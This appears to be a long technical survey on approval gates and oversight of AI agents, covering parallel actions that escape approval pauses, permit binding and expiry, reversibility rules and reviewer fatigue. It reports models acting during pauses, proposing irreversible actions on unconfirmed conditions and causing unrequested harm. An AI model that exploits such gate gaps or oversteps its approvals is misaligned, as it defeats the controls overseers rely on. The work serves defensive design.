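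### One branch waits while another acts

All five frameworks that can request approval before an action failed the first requirement in the same way. When an agent requests several tool calls at once, the framework runs them in parallel branches, and waiting for approval pauses only the branch that needs it.

Suppose an invoice lists a new account number for a supplier. At 18:00 the accounting agent proposes the payment and, in the same step, enters the new number in the supplier register. The payment waits for approval, but the register changes immediately. At 21:16 the reviewer recognises the invoice as a forgery and refuses the payment. By then the forger's account number has been in the register for more than three hours, and the agent may use it to pay the supplier's next genuine invoice.

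A faster reviewer would not have prevented this, because in every failing test the parallel action finished within the step that started the pause, before anyone could have replied. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions run during the pause. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval did. None of the 331 actions on parallel branches due in a later step did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

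Whether this is a failure of procedural safety depends on what the company meant the gate to cover. If it meant to gate only the payment, no gated action ran without approval, and the reviewer expected the pause to cover more than it did. If it believed that pausing the run would also hold the register change, the gate let through an action it was supposed to hold. Khan calls the problem a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does, and leaves the frameworks' maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

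To see whether real models trigger the fault, Khan gave three tasks to four models, with 300 runs per model, and connected them to LangGraph. The workflow had an approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel one. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action executed during the pause:

| Model | Runs in which the action executed during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
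| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

The action got past the approval gate whenever a model requested it together with a harmless lookup, and only then. The 18% total therefore measures how often these four models combine such calls on tasks Khan selected because they encourage this, not how often approvals fail in ordinary use. None of the four is among the leading models of late 2026.

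Other tasks gave very different rates. On a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude never combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup in the 71 batches of calls where they could have. But when Khan set tasks that needed two separate actions, such as deploying a program and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, but no user in them described a parallel action that ran during an approval pause. Users might not notice one, since they may assume the action happened after they replied.

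### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework running parallel branches has only three options when an approval pauses just one branch. It can make every action in the step wait, which gives up the benefit of parallelism. It can let the other actions proceed, as the five frameworks do. Or it can require permission for each action just before it takes effect, from a component that does not follow the step's schedule.

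That component could be part of the framework. Khan built it as a separate program, called SoundGate, so that one gate can serve several frameworks without waiting for each to fix its own code. It works like this:

1. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identifier of the run and a key that names the action, such as "refund for order 417".

2. SoundGate refuses if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released an action with that key in the run, or if the reviewer has refused it.

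3. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action at once.

4. The tool acts only after a release.

In the payment example, the agent would also have to ask SoundGate before changing the register. If the company had marked that change as needing approval, it would have waited along with the payment. The agent doesn't need to ask before harmless lookups, so the rest of its work continues.

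With every consequential action going through SoundGate, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. A gate that blocked everything would produce the same result, so Khan also ran 20 customer-service conversations in which a program immediately approved each request. All 20 changes the agent tried to make went through.

If the agent creates a new key each time it retries a payment, SoundGate cannot recognise the repeat, and the supplier may get paid twice. If two invoices share a key, SoundGate refuses the second payment as a duplicate.

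Even with good keys, an approved payment can fail to go out. SoundGate can record a release on disk and then crash before its reply reaches the tool. When the tool retries, SoundGate refuses because it has already released that action, and the payment won't go out until someone notices. This is the two generals' problem of the unconfirmed message, now between two programs. SoundGate risks a missed payment rather than a duplicate, so it guarantees at most one payment per key but can't guarantee exactly one.

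### What the proofs cover

Khan used software to prove that a mathematical model of SoundGate's decision logic meets the four requirements for any number of runs and actions. A second tool checked all of the roughly 75 million reachable states of a small configuration and found no violations. To check that the real program matches the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both and found no differences. This tests the program thoroughly but does not prove that it meets the requirements.

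The work exposed two errors that ordinary tests had missed, and Khan fixed both. In the first, an agent could resubmit a held action, this time marked as not needing approval. SoundGate released it but kept the original request open, so a later approval would have released it again. In the second, SoundGate recorded an action as both released and refused if a refusal arrived after the release.

All of this depends on every action passing through SoundGate, the same condition that Schneider's monitors need. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, that tool runs without approval and nobody gets a warning. To make such mistakes visible, Khan also ran tools on a restricted network where they could reach only SoundGate. A tool that tried to contact an outside service directly got an error. This catches e-mails and bank payments that bypass SoundGate, but not writes to shared files,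 which need separate restrictions.

Because Khan deliberately leaves liveness out, a payment that waits forever violates none of the four requirements. If SoundGate itself is down, tools have to treat the missing reply as a refusal. A company that wants a deadline can add a timer that sends a refusal when time runs out. Khan tested a half-second timer, and an approval that arrived after the limit could not revive the action. Every request gets an answer as long as the timer works, but this again applies the fail-closed rule, which may discard a genuine payment.

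*Faramesh* lists liveness among its guarantees, but defines it as every action eventually receiving a decision to permit, deny or defer it. A payment that the system defers and never looks at again meets that definition, even though the supplier gets no money.

### When an approval no longer fits the action

Even if the gate holds the payment until an approval arrives, it may then execute something other than what was approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about this problem from three products (Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw). The vendors have fixed all 17 faults. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, so the collection shows how approvals can go wrong but not how often they do.

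In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what ran, even though nothing changed between approval and execution. For example, the screen showed a command but left out some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as when a user approved running a script, someone rewrote the script, and the old approval still allowed the new version to run.

The remedy for the first kind of fault is to bind the approval to the exact action. *Guarded Commits*, described earlier, compares the approved content with the pending action for this reason. *Faramesh* first converts each proposal to a standard form, so that the order of its fields or the choice between "prod" and "production" makes no difference. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content does, and issues a permit for that hash. In its tests, all 10,000 attempts to use a valid permit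 on a different action failed.

Two rent payments with identical fields have the same fingerprint, and *Faramesh* treats the second as a repeat unless its policy allows repeats. The proposal should therefore include a unique value, such as the invoice number. If the proposal refers to a file, it should also include a fingerprint of the file's contents, because the contents can change while the file name stays the same.

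Binding does not help when the action stays the same but the circumstances change. Suppose the reviewer approves the 40,000-euro payment at 21:16, a colleague cancels the order at 21:30, and the gate pays at 21:40. The sum, account and invoice all match the approval, but the company no longer owes the money. To catch this, the gate has to check the order again before it pays.

*Faramesh*, which evaluates an approved action again before releasing it, also puts the policy version and a fingerprint of the recorded circumstances into each permit. The tool rejects a permit if either is out of date. All 50,000 attempts to act under an old policy failed. However, an unrelated change can also invalidate a permit. The recorded circumstances can include shared budgets and rate limits, so a purchase by another agent might force the gate to evaluate the payment again.

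### Checking and acting in one operation

If the gate makes a second check and then pays as a separate step, the colleague may still cancel the order in the few milliseconds between the two. Santos-Grueiro tested this in three systems, which managed web pages, support tickets and parallel tasks. In each, an action lost its authorisation just after a check. A design that checked and then wrote still carried out the action in all three systems, while designs that made the check part of the write, so that nothing could happen in between, did not carry it out in any.

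The gate must also check that a single approval meets all the conditions. Suppose the reviewer approves version 7 of an invoice, then approves version 8 when the supplier issues it. The reviewer later withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. A poorly designed gate might check separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval matches the current version. Both checks would pass, because the first approval is in force and the second matches version 8, even though no approval meets both conditions. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in constructed cases.

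LangChain, a library for building agents, runs an approved call without rechecking the circumstances. Santos-Grueiro altered the circumstances after models had requested a change and before the approval took effect. LangChain made all 28 requested changes, although none was still authorised. In matching tests, a check added just before the tool ran blocked all 28. The model could not have caught the problem, because in LangChain it gets no turn between approval and execution.

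Strict checks can also block safe actions. In another test, each of five models asked to make two changes to the same ticket, and both changes received approval for version 7. The first change created version 8, so the added checks blocked the second. The same could happen when a reviewer approves the ten payments to one supplier as a group, if each payment updates the supplier's file and the approvals cover only the old version. The company can avoid this by binding each approval to the relevant facts, such as the account number and the amount owed, instead of the whole file.

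### Expiry times and clock error

If approvals and payments are in one database, the gate can check the approval and make the payment in one operation. If they are in separate systems, an approval may no longer be in force by the time the payment system acts on it. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use permit that expires after a set time τ. The approval system issues it for one exact action, and the payment system uses it up as it pays.

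The limit on how old a permit can be depends on the clocks. Suppose each system's clock is within ε of the true time. If the approval system's clock is fast by ε, it sets the expiry time ε too late. If the payment system's clock is also slow by ε, it notices the expiry another ε late. So the payment can happen at most

τ + 2ε

after the approval system issues the permit. If the errors go the other way, the permit may last only τ − 2ε. With a ten-minute permit and clocks that may be a minute off, the permit lasts between 8 and 12 minutes. The reviewer may withdraw the approval during that time, but the payment system doesn't know this and can still pay.

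A shorter-lived permit reduces this risk, but it can expire before anyone uses it. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, 16 simulated users each tried to change a different record at once. No attempt succeeded with 10-millisecond permits, and almost none did with 100-millisecond permits, because a typical permit took 342 milliseconds to reach the point of use. With one-second permits, nearly 99% succeeded. On cloud machines, where each user had a separate process, the typical delay fell to about 21 milliseconds, and more than 95% of attempts succeeded with 100-millisecond permits.

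When all 16 users tried to change the same record, only one in 16 succeeded, even with permits that lasted ten seconds. The first change made every other permit out of date, which a longer permit lifetime could not prevent.

### Approvals that always arrive too late

These delays were between machines, but a person's approval can fail in the same way over minutes. Suppose each approval is valid for five minutes after the reviewer signs it, but a security scanner holds every message to the gate for eight minutes. The clocks are exact, and the reviewer always takes 12 minutes to answer.

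1. At 18:00 the gate sends a request to pay a genuine invoice.

2. At 18:12 the reviewer approves it. The approval will expire at 18:17.

3. At 18:20 the approval reaches the gate, which rejects it as expired and sends a new request.

4. At 18:32 the reviewer approves the payment again, and that approval arrives at 18:40, three minutes too late.

By midnight the reviewer has approved the same invoice 18 times, but the supplier still hasn't been paid. The reviewer's decisions are all correct, and every reply arrives within 20 minutes. Without the expiry rule, the gate would have allowed the payment at 18:20.

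Let d be the time from signing to execution. An approval is certain to work if d is below τ − 2ε, and certain to fail if d is above τ + 2ε. If d varies, some approvals arrive in time, but the repeats add to the reviewer's queue. Suppose d follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten minutes, five genuine proposals arrive per hour, and the gate asks again whenever an approval expires:

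| Approval valid for | Approvals that arrive in time | Average reviews per payment | Reviews needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 39% | 2.5 | 12.7 |
| 15 minutes | 78% | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 60 minutes | 99.8% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

If approvals last 60 minutes, a reviewer who can answer ten requests an hour would be idle half the time. If they last five minutes, the same reviewer falls further behind every hour. A shorter expiry therefore improves safety, because outdated approvals stop working sooner, but it reduces liveness, because slow approvals may no longer count.

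Starting an approval's validity period earlier makes the problem worse. In the example from the beginning, the reviewer opened the request 190 minutes after it arrived. If the approval had been valid for one hour from the time of the request, that hour would have ended before the reviewer opened it.

The company can often avoid the choice by treating the two delays separately. The approval system can record the reviewer's approval as valid until midnight and let the reviewer withdraw it at any time. Just before paying, the gate requests a permit from that system that lasts one second. Only the machines' delay then has to fit within the short limit. If the approval system is down, the gate can't get a permit, and the payment waits.

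### A protocol that signed off nothing

No run in the *LoopSkill* coding experiment reached final sign-off, which shows how far a gate's own checks can reduce liveness. Slow human replies can't explain this result, because the reviewer was a language model. The paper discusses the known biases of model review and doesn't present it as independent human judgement.

The experiment used 20 tasks in which an agent had to repair a fault in real software within 30 minutes. An ordinary coding agent produced a correct repair in 14 of 20 runs. An agent with a separate reviewer did so in 11 of 19 scored runs, and the full LoopSkill protocol in 7 of 19. Hidden tests determined whether each repair was correct, regardless of what the protocol had recorded.

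None of the seven correct repairs or the 12 incorrect ones got final sign-off. This is no evidence that the checks can tell good work from bad, since a protocol that never signs anything off would produce the same result.

The 19 runs failed for these reasons:

| Where the run failed | Runs |
|---|---|
| The report or the fingerprint of the changed files did not have the required form | 8 |
| The protocol could not register the run or confirm a task's identity | 6 |
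| A message had gone out, but the protocol could not establish what had become of it | 3 |
| The agent broke a start-up rule or tried to open a forbidden file | 2 |

In several of the eight runs in the first row, the repair was finished and only the report was faulty. The three runs with an unresolved message resemble SoundGate's lost release. The protocol did not resend the message, because an agent might then have done the work twice, and it used up its recovery budget without getting a valid confirmation.

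The comparison between the three set-ups is weak evidence. The researchers planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results. On the 18 tasks where both could be compared, the agent with a reviewer succeeded on four that LoopSkill failed, and LoopSkill never succeeded where that agent failed, but a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.125). The evidence that the protocol fails to finish is much stronger. If it completed 15% of runs, and runs were independent, the probability of 19 failures in a row would be about 5%.

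A longer time limit might have helped some runs succeed, but not those the protocol had already rejected for a malformed report. *LoopSkill* recommends keeping the checks but letting ordinary software fill in the identifiers and fingerprints, so the model only has to decide what to change and how. This removes a source of failure without accepting any report that the old checks would have rejected.

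A company can check its own gate for the same fault before relying on it by submitting a batch of harmless test payments and having a program approve each one immediately. Any payment that still doesn't go out failed because of the gate, not because a reviewer was slow.

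## Continuing with reversible work while a request is pending

An agent can continue with reversible work after asking for approval. While the 40,000-euro payment is pending, the agent can match the invoice to the order and draft the ledger entry. If the reviewer refuses the payment, the agent deletes the draft. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent receives an identifier for the pending approval, turns to other tasks and resumes the paused one when the reply arrives.

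The agent then needs a rule for what it may do while it waits for an answer. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) give one for a robot that maintains an unstaffed base near the Moon's south pole, and test it in simulation. The robot may take reversible actions based on assumptions, but it must confirm every condition, including permission from Earth, before it takes an irreversible one.

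### True, false or unknown

Huang and colleagues assume that the language model planning the robot's work may propose any action. A separate program, the executor, determines whether each proposed action may run. For every fact that matters to the task, the executor stores one of three values: true, false or unknown. It marks a fact true or false only on the basis of measurements and a few trusted starting facts, such as surveyed positions, and not on the inventory list or the planner's claims. If sensor readings don't show whether an action worked, the executor marks the facts that the action should have changed as unknown.

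An action is irreversible if the robot's reversible actions cannot restore the earlier state. Let s be a state in which the action's conditions hold, s′ any different state that the action can produce, and Reach(s′) the states the robot can get to from s′ when its reversible actions work as intended. The definition is:

s ∉ Reach(s′) for every such s and s′

Whether an action is reversible depends on what the robot can do. Astronauts could replace a damaged connector, but the robot can't, so damaging one is irreversible for the robot.

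The executor applies one of two tests:

- A reversible action may run if none of its conditions is known to be false.
- An irreversible action may run only if all of its conditions are known to be true.

The tests differ only when a condition is unknown. If the inventory lists a spare part on a shelf, the robot can try to pick it up, and it loses a few seconds if the shelf is empty. After a failed attempt, the executor requires a measurement before the robot relies on the same unknown fact again. Permission from Earth is one more condition of a restricted action, and the robot can check it only by asking Earth. The executor therefore needs no separate approval mechanism.

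### A repair that needs permission from Earth

In the main example, the breaker of a power unit has tripped.

1. The robot resets the breaker, which trips again within seconds because a module inside the unit has failed.

2. The only spare in the inventory is unusable. Other units contain working modules, but these units are switched on, and removing a module from a live unit permanently damages its connector. Flight rules therefore require permission from Earth.

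3. The robot sends the request. While it waits, it takes the failed module out of the tripped unit. This is reversible because that unit has no power.

4. If the planner proposes removing the good module before the reply arrives, the executor holds that action back.

5. Once Earth approves, the robot removes the good module, installs it in the tripped unit and resets the breaker. If Earth refuses, the good module stays where it is.

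At the lunar pole, Earth sometimes sinks below the horizon, and the robot then loses contact. A message takes 4.27 seconds each way, including three seconds for relays and processing, and Huang and colleagues allow 300 seconds for a flight controller's review. A reply therefore takes:

2 × 4.27 + 300 = 308.54 ≈ 308.5 seconds

The robot must send its request at least 308.5 seconds before contact ends. If Earth sets 925 seconds after the start of the mission, the latest time to send it is 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds. In the simulated scenario, Earth doesn't rise again for 13.4 days. Only the reply has to arrive before Earth sets. The robot can remove the module later, because permissions never expire in this model.

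The order of the checks can matter. Suppose that at 612 seconds, a robot needs both permission and a reading of a part's label before it can act, and reading the label takes 5.7 seconds. If it reads the label first, it finishes at 617.7 seconds, too late to request permission from Earth. If it sends the request first, it can read the label while it waits for the reply.

Huang and colleagues ran this repair three times with contact ending at 925 seconds. In two runs, the robot requested permission in time, received it and finished the repair. In the third, the planner didn't propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and the executor stopped the mission a tenth of a second later. The executor enforces the deadline, but the planner determines when the request is made. A gate could instead send the request as soon as a plan contains an action that needs approval, although reviewers would then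 spend time on plans that the agent later drops.

### Safety for any planner

The first theorem states that no irreversible action runs while one of its conditions is false, and that no restricted action runs before the robot has received permission. It holds for any planner and any inventory list, however wrong. It assumes that:

- the trusted starting facts are true
- each action changes only the facts listed for it
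- sensors are right whenever they give a definite result
- nothing changes between the last reading of the equipment's status and the action that follows.

The proof goes through a run step by step. The executor's stored facts are correct at the start, and each later update either records a correct measurement or marks a fact as unknown, so no stored fact is ever wrong. The executor runs an irreversible action only if it has stored all of the action's conditions as true, so those conditions are true when the action runs.

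The theorem assumes that Earth's answer is fixed before the robot asks, so a refusal is permanent. It also counts any removal made with permission as safe. If a controller approved a removal that cut power to something important, the robot would still count as safe under the theorem. For an approval gate, the theorem therefore gives procedural safety, but it gives outcome safety only if the reviewer is right.

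### The least a robot must spend on checking

The second theorem concerns the cost of safety. Suppose the planner proposes an irreversible action at time t, and U is the set of its conditions that are still unknown. The executor looks for the cheapest series of checks σ₁, …, σₖ that settles all of U:

c*(U, t) = min [c(σ₁) + … + c(σₖ)]

Here c(σ) is the time a check takes, and each check must start before its own deadline. The theorem covers every method that relies only on the clock and the stored facts and that confirms all conditions before acting irreversibly. No such method can take less time than the fastest series of checks, because its steps before the action must settle every condition in U and so are one of the series over which the minimum is taken.

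The executor's own checks are the fastest option except when an ordinary action would settle a condition sooner than a sensor, a possibility the executor doesn't account for. In the physics simulation, it ordered checks before an irreversible action 19 times. In 17 cases it spent the minimum time, a single 5.7-second label reading. In the other two it spent more than 150 seconds when about 65 might have been enough.

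If no series of checks can meet its deadlines, none of these methods can carry out the action during the rest of the mission. The executor then stops in what Huang and colleagues call a certified hold, which identifies the blocked action and why it is blocked. Unlike an ordinary timeout, which shows only that nobody answered in time, a certified hold shows that waiting longer would not help.

The certificate is only as reliable as the assumed delay. When the planner proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, 201.5 seconds of contact with Earth remained. The hold was correct only because the model fixes the review at 300 seconds; a controller who decided within about 190 seconds could have answered before contact ended. If a review took 310 seconds, the reply to a request sent at 616 seconds would arrive after Earth had set. Human reviewers' delays vary, so a company would need a minimum delay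 to certify that it is too late to ask and a maximum delay to be sure that it is early enough.

### Success or a certified hold

According to the third theorem, every run ends with probability 1, either with the goal confirmed or in a certified hold. This needs stronger assumptions than safety does. Besides those of the first theorem, they are:

- The robot can check every unknown condition at any time, except Earth's permission.
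- Every action has some chance of working and of giving a definite result.
- Some plan of limited length can still reach the goal from every situation that arises.
- The planner always finds such a plan.

The proof again uses a quantity that cannot fall forever. This quantity is the number of unknown facts, counting a fact twice if the robot hasn't yet made a failed attempt that relied on it. While actions work and sensors give definite results, each round of planning either settles a fact, uses up one of these attempts or is one of a limited number of exceptions, such as a missed deadline, so the run ends within a fixed number of rounds. A failed action can delay this, but a long enough streak of successes always has some probability p > 0. The probability that no such streak has occurred after k tries is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

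For the repairs, the fixed number is 1,523 rounds. In 1,000 simulated trials with realistic failure rates and a planner that always finds a plan, the longest trial took 25 rounds.

This guarantee is weaker than liveness as defined for approval gates. If the robot asks too late for a permission that Earth would have given, the run ends in a certified hold, which satisfies the theorem, but the robot never takes the safe action it requested.

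### What the tests found

Huang and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones, one that confirms every condition before any action and one that acts on assumptions throughout. They ran the comparison in a fast simulation with a search program as the planner, and in a slower physics simulation with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| | Confirm everything | Confirm only before irreversible actions | Act on assumptions |
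|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trials in which an irreversible action ran on a false condition | 0 of 21,000 | 0 of 21,000 | About 7% |
| Physics-simulation runs completed | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Median time, as a multiple of the fastest run on the same mission | 1.50 | 1.10 | 1.13 |

The 21,000 trials had perfect sensors but included planners that made a mistake in every plan with an irreversible action, and inventory lists in which every entry was false.

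Another set of 28,000 trials tested the repair when Earth refuses half of all requests. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, the robot never removed the module before it had permission. It completed the repair in 14,022 trials, ended in a certified hold after a refusal in 13,965, and ended some other way in the remaining 13. Under the rule that acts on assumptions, the robot removed the module before the reply in 27,999 trials, and Earth would have refused in 14,169 of them.

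In 58 physics-simulation runs under the new rule, the language model made the same kind of mistake on its own 19 times, proposing an irreversible action with an unconfirmed condition. The researchers inserted four more such proposals, and the executor held back all 23. In 36 runs under the rule of acting on assumptions, the robot carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight caused harm. Two were removals from a live unit, which Earth then refused to approve. In the other six, the robot delivered cargo to a stand that was already full, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the robot couldn't pick it up.

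Waiting for Earth under the new rule raised the median time for a successful repair from 693.5 seconds to 806.8 seconds. This increase of 113.3 seconds is smaller than the 308.5 seconds a reply takes because the robot did other work in the meantime.

A check can add much more delay if it is required late. In one delivery, the robot had already picked up the cargo when the executor required a label reading, which takes 5.7 seconds but needs an empty gripper. Putting the cargo back, reading the label and picking the cargo up again took more than eight minutes.

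Confirming everything was slower and could leave the robot stuck. In 319 trials, the robot could not confirm what it was holding without putting it down, could not put it down without confirming that a shelf was free, and could not check a shelf without an empty gripper. A company could create the same kind of deadlock by requiring approval for every action, including those needed to prepare a request.

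The first theorem assumes that the sensors are correct, so Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when they are wrong. With error rates of up to 2%, none of 5,000 trials had a harmful irreversible action. Such actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials at a 5% error rate and 4 of 1,000 at 10%. The simulated robot's own sensors were wrong 0.72% of the time. These trials drew each error independently, so they don't show what would happen if one shadow caused errors in several cameras at once.

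Two other results make the rule look less dependable outside the simulation. First, the robot dropped objects 10 times in 196 attempts to pick up or place something. Both actions count as reversible, but that definition assumes they work as intended. The robot can't pick anything up from the ground, and five of the 58 runs failed because an item had ended up where the robot couldn't reach it. Second, the mission clock stopped while the language model was generating responses, which took a median of 744 seconds per run. With only 925 seconds of contact, that delay could easily make the robot ask too late, though it wouldn't make the robot less safe, because the executor checks the time just before it acts.

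### Which software actions are reversible?

The lunar robot has only two kinds of irreversible action: removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place. Software agents have many more, and they are harder to recognise.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An e-mail fails the third requirement even if the agent can delete it from the recipient's inbox, and so does confidential data that has reached another company. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences. Restoring a file on the agent's computer, for example, doesn't retract a version that users have already downloaded.

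Some actions are reversible only under certain conditions. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a shopping agent that can put an item in a cart and place an order. Removing the item from the cart costs one unit. After ordering, the agent needs at least 3 units to get back to a full cart if the order hasn't shipped and 12 if it has. If the item can sell out each time the agent tries to add it again, the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

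Huang and colleagues' definition does not class placing this order as irreversible, because the agent can sometimes undo it, so their rule would let the agent order on an assumption. A software gate instead needs to treat an action as irreversible unless the agent can undo every possible outcome at an acceptable cost. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person when there is no such guarantee.

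This rule can fail if actions are misclassified. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles the two kinds of action much as the lunar executor does. An agent booking a holiday reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately, but the system holds the confirmation e-mail until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight falls through, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the e-mail. In tests, the system held back all 500 messages that should not have gone out and sent all 500 valid ones. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the messages, 300 of 500 went out.

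People don't always agree on a tool's reversibility class. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools that agents use. When one of them reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were in a less reversible class.

Even a correct undo can damage other people's work if they have made changes in the meantime. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's paragraph, but when the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. The longer a request stays open, the more likely someone is to have built on the agent's provisional work, so an agent that expects to wait overnight should keep that work in a private copy.

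### Reversible steps that add up to an irreversible one

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from their combination. In the earlier example, an agent entered a forger's account number in the supplier register while its payment waited for approval. Changing the register is reversible, since the agent can restore the old number. But if another payment uses the new number first, restoring the register doesn't bring the money back.

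*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent investigating a system failure. The agent reads log files that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary in the team's chat. Reading and summarising change nothing, and posting an update is routine, but if the summary reveals the key, the disclosure cannot be undone once someone has read it.

*Cordon* treats the whole task as one unit:

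1. The agent changes files only in a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox.

2. The system records which results the agent used to produce each file and message.

3. At the end it checks everything together. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards them all.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 workflows they had built around such combinations. An agent without checks caused the harm in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences prevented it in 14, and *Cordon* prevented it in all 45. Since the workflows contain the kinds of risk *Cordon* checks for, the result shows that checking a whole task can work, but not how many dangerous combinations such checks would miss in practice.

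A simpler approach is to make the rule stricter as a session goes on. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The rule would have paused that action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for a rule requiring approval for every change. The 11 additional cases all involved fetching a web page, which looks like reading but can send data out in the address. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have led to nine more approval requests than the other rule's 1,895.

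Holding back a whole task also limits what the agent can do while it waits. A message held in the outbox gets no reply, so the agent can't do work that depends on the reply. If the register change and the payment are held together, the agent can still check other invoices, but it can't ask the supplier to confirm the new account number unless that message is approved separately.

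## When the reviewer approves the wrong action

A gate that satisfies procedural safety still pays any forger whose invoice the reviewer approves. Let e be the share of unsafe proposals that the reviewer approves when replying. If the gate fails closed and never acts without an approval, the probability that a proposal is unsafe and executes is:

p × F × e

Here p is again the share of unsafe proposals and F the probability of a reply by the deadline. Outcome safety requires this product to be zero, so if unsafe proposals arrive and people answer them, e must be zero. Requiring approval for every action does not reduce e. Unless e is zero, faster replies raise the risk. If the reviewer approves half of the forged invoices they answer, the gate lets through 9 of the 20 when 90% of requests get a timely reply, and 10 when all of them do.

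### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of how often people approve something they should refuse. It tested permission prompts in the company's coding agent:

1. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

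2. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

3. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved. Anthropic compared the answers with those of its automated check, called auto mode, on the same commands.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

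| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A gate that required both to agree would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed the same.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show careless reviewing, since even a perfect reviewer in the payment example would approve 98%. The planted commands are much better evidence. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they evidently engage more with plans than with single commands. But they may reject a plan for being clumsy, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

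The study has clear limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and some may have assumed that a test environment was harmless. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report the rate of wrongly blocked commands for this study.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on these results, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must constantly click "OK" don't keep a system safe, but points to the 11% of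 commands that the check missed and wants more independent confirmation.

### What such a reviewer is worth

Invoices aren't shell commands, but the testers' rate shows what is at stake. Suppose the reviewer approves every genuine invoice and catches 13.6% of the forged ones, so that e is 86.4%. A reply is then worth:

784 − 0.02 × 0.864 × 40,000 = 784 − 691.20 = 92.80 euros

Asking the reviewer is worth 784 euros if the reviewer is perfect, but 24 euros at the 5% detection rate late in a session. If more than about 2.3% of invoices are forged, refusing every invoice is cheaper than asking a reviewer who catches 13.6% of the forgeries. The company can't rule this out, because its true share of forged invoices may be as high as 2.9%.

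A company can measure e the way Anthropic did, by planting forged invoices that the gate discards even if someone approves them. But testing can't prove that e is zero. Even if reviewers catch 100 out of 100 planted forgeries, e could still be as high as about 3%.

### When asking more often makes review worse

The usual name for the decline over a session is approval fatigue: people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them closely. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what this does to a gate that chooses which actions to send to a reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability:

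r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of requests they can answer before tiring. When C = 25, the reviewer catches all wrong actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 125 actions, five of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. If this reviewer has to check all 125, they miss about 2.6 of the dangerous ones on average. If a rough automatic filter first lets the 100 least suspicious actions through, including one dangerous one, the reviewer sees only 25 and catches the other four dangerous ones. One dangerous action then runs instead of about 2.6. But if the filter let three dangerous actions through, having the reviewer check everything would be safer.

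Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions, with a language model scoring the less obvious ones for risk. For each capacity, the simulation looked for the share of actions to send to the reviewer that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that execute at that share | Dangerous actions that execute if the gate asks about everything |
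|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
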